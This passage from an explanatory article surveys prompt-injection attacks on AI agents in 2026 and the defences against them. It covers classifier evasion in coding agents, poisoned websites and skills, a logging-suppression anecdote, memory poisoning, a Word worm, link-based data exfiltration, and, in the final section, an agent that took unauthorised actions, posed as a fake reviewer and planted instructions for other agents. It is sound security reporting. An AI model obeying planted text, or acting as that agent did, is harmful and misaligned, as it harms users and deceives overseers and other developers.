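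The zero is limited evidence of auto mode's effectiveness. Anthropic also reports that with auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against its latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode could have stopped only those two. The test mainly shows that the models resisted these particular attacks. Trajectory Labs had developed them against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, so it had not looked for weaknesses specific to the newer ones.

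The comparison with OpenAI also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test did not include the safeguards in each company's own browser product. OpenAI had updated its review mode by the time Anthropic published.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he would love to believe it. He agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but he worried about the dangerous commands it had let through in the study and wanted independent confirmation of the result on injection. He also proposed a test in which a programmer installs someone else's package, and the setup instructions include fetching some files with a second tool before running the tests. That second tool steals data. He couldn't see how auto mode would catch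 this, because following setup instructions is a normal part of a coding agent's work.

### Attacks on auto mode

Independent results soon followed, but they did not give him the confirmation he had hoped for. On 12 August veganmosfet reported that Opus 5 in auto mode had downloaded and executed untrusted code in six of ten trials, starting from a routine command in a project that contained a single picture. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes injections spread through a library's source code. When a programmer asked Claude Code in auto mode, or Codex in its equivalent, to check the library for security problems, the injections took over the agent. The attack worked on models including Sonnet 5, which had not failed once in Trajectory Labs' test.

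The attack that got the most attention came from Johann Rehberger at the end of August. He asked Opus 5 to summarise a web page, and in most of his attempts Claude ended up executing code from his website. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tested three versions five times each, and each version worked three or four times. He described the results as representative of a motivated attacker, but not comprehensive.

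In a few runs Claude noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. The classifier had allowed the program to start because the earlier steps had looked harmless.

On the discussion site Lobste.rs, the commenter hyperpape objected that this was not a classic prompt injection. Rehberger had set up the website and its files so that Claude would run his code because of its own reasonable decisions, not a planted instruction. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack".

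The distinction doesn't matter to someone whose computer an attacker controls, but it affects how to interpret Anthropic's zero. Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions, so an attack without any doesn't contradict its result. Probes that look for instructions also wouldn't detect such an attack. The people who carried out the other two attacks described them as injections. Those attacks used different scenarios, so they don't disprove the 720 results either, but they show that a perfect score in 72 scenarios is weak evidence about other scenarios.

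Rehberger reported his attack to Anthropic, which replied that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode was "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic's announcement had said, near the end, that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger and Willison both recommend isolating a coding agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access, so that it can do little harm if it runs the wrong code. David C gave much the same advice in 2023.

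Anthropic continued with its plans and announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams. This is probably still an improvement for someone who approves every request without reading it.

### Thousands of attacks, a few ideas

The number of attacks a model has resisted is a poor guide to its safety if most of them repeat one idea. In Gray Swan's competition on indirect injection, the organisers removed duplicates only when the text was identical, so the benchmark included 63 nearly identical attacks that one participant had written from a single template. The template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios.

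Researchers at three universities in Canada, China and Sweden tested how this affects training. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), they used two automated attack programs on a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on both.

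The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful new attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks in which the original model was already weak, but they found the same pattern in three of their four experiments. They think the programs keep rewording one trick that works. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but these compared wording, so a program could pass them by changing capital letters.

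The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacking program for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the difficult tasks. The trained Qwen model completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent, so it hadn't become safer by refusing tasks.

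In one test, PromptGuard, a detector that removes any document it flags as suspicious, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But the agent using it finished only 16 percent of its users' tasks, because PromptGuard had removed documents the agent needed.

### Injections on public websites

Until 2026 the evidence of indirect injection came mostly from researchers attacking their own accounts. People also hid text in their own pages and documents, usually to make themselves look good. In 2023 Greshake made a tool that added invisible praise to a CV, and by July 2026 Willison could mention hidden white text in job applications as a familiar trick. Applicants did this to get interviews, whereas the people behind the websites that companies began to report in 2026 wanted money.

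The security company Zscaler found two such campaigns, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In both, the attackers had pushed their pages up the search rankings and hidden instructions where human visitors wouldn't see them, a combination Greshake's team had predicted in 2023. In the first, the attackers imitated the documentation of a programming library and told coding agents that fixing an error required a three-dollar licence, payable to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, the attackers imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency-tracking service, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

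Zscaler tested 26 models in its own agent by sending it to the websites, and four of them made the payment. On the second website, two models accepted the fake, but none did when they could compare it with the real one. The websites were on the open web and the attackers clearly meant to deceive agents, but the payments happened only in Zscaler's tests, and Mascellino's report doesn't mention anyone who lost money. The owners of the first website were also trying to cheat human programmers, so they may not have expected much from agents.

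Other reports are harder to assess. Spargo's *The hidden security risks of using AI agents for everyday tasks* mentions research that Google published in April on how malicious websites could manipulate browsing agents, but gives no figures. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

Attackers can also plant instructions in the add-ons that people install for their agents. Between July and October, Ox Security examined 542,207 software components, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, and "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. Among the components that Ox flagged as suspicious, prompt injection or a related trick appeared in 22 percent of the MCP servers and 26 percent of the skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers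 Find a New AI Attack Path*. These percentages cover only suspicious components, so they don't measure how likely someone is to install a bad one. They suggest that attackers had started to write instructions for the agent itself. None of the suspicious skills contained code that ran on installation, which is a common sign of ordinary malicious software.

The clearest claim of actual harm is an anecdote that Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told the French technology site Clubic for its article *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. He described a business that used AI agents to read its security logs for signs of an attack. He said hackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field that accompanies every web request, telling the agent to stop recording traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed, and the hackers got in unnoticed,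 then used a second message to tell it to resume recording.

The story is plausible because strangers can write text that ends up in the logs an agent reads. But Merveille did not name the business, works for a company that sells protection, and gave no evidence that anyone could check. A successful attack of this kind would leave few traces, so the shortage of documented victims doesn't show that there are none.

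Security specialists report little criminal use of one variant, memory poisoning. The injection gets an assistant to store a false fact or an instruction that it acts on weeks later, as Greshake's mock assistant did in 2023. Chu cites a 2025 study in which such an attack planted its text 98.2 percent of the time. In November 2026, however, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro, for the article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the technique's users were still mostly researchers.

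### A worm in Word

In July Håkon Måløy showed that an injection could copy itself from one Microsoft Word document to another. According to Willison, the attacker hides instructions in a document that somebody later uses as source material when writing with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Copilot may take the instructions as part of the user's request, change the new document as they direct, and copy the hidden text into it. Anyone who uses the new document in the same way can spread the instructions further, even if the original no longer exists.

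Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had demonstrated a worm in 2024 in an email application they wrote themselves, whereas Måløy's worked in a product that many offices already had. Måløy's worm needs more help from people than the email worm did, because someone has to choose an infected document as a source each time it spreads, but many people do reuse old documents at work. It was a demonstration, and Willison reports no outbreak.

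Måløy had told Microsoft first and given it 144 days to work on a fix. After that time, Microsoft still could not stop every attack of this kind, which did not surprise Willison.

### Lockdown Mode

In June OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode on personal ChatGPT accounts, including free ones. It restricts the requests that ChatGPT can send over the internet, which makes it harder for an injection to get private data to an attacker. Willison thought the feature looked very good. It addresses the last of his three conditions for data theft, which he considered the easiest to remove without making an assistant much less useful.

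OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out. ChatGPT can still read one in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page and give a wrong answer as a result. A similar restriction wouldn't stop the Word worm either, because it spreads through documents that people share themselves. Lockdown Mode therefore limits only one kind of damage, but unlike a classifier, it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

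A fixed limit can still have a gap. Claude's tool for reading web pages was only supposed to open addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an injection couldn't leak private data by putting it in a made-up address. Ayush Paul discovered that the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. He built a website with a page for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by moving from link to link. Anthropic stopped the tool from following such links, which ended this particular attack, whereas no one can be sure that retraining a model will end an attack.

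### An agent that planted an injection

People wrote the injections in all of these cases, but in late July an AI agent wrote one. The UK AI Security Institute was testing how well models could solve hacking exercises, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

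In the most serious case, according to Willison's account of the institute's report, Claude Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken an unrelated software project for part of its exercise. It tried to get malicious code accepted into the project and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also hid an injection in a bug report for any coding agent that might read it, and left a fake message telling the next agent that the code already had approval. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone.

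Indirect prompt injection is usually described as a human attacker misusing a model. In this case a model was the attacker, and its targets included other models. Someone defending a coding agent can treat the hidden text the same way whoever wrote it, but who wrote it matters more to AI safety researchers. In 2023 some of them had dismissed misbehaving chatbots because a person had worked hard to cause the misbehaviour. People had some part in this attack too, because they had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and removed its safeguards, but nobody had told it to attack the project or to plant instructions for other agents.
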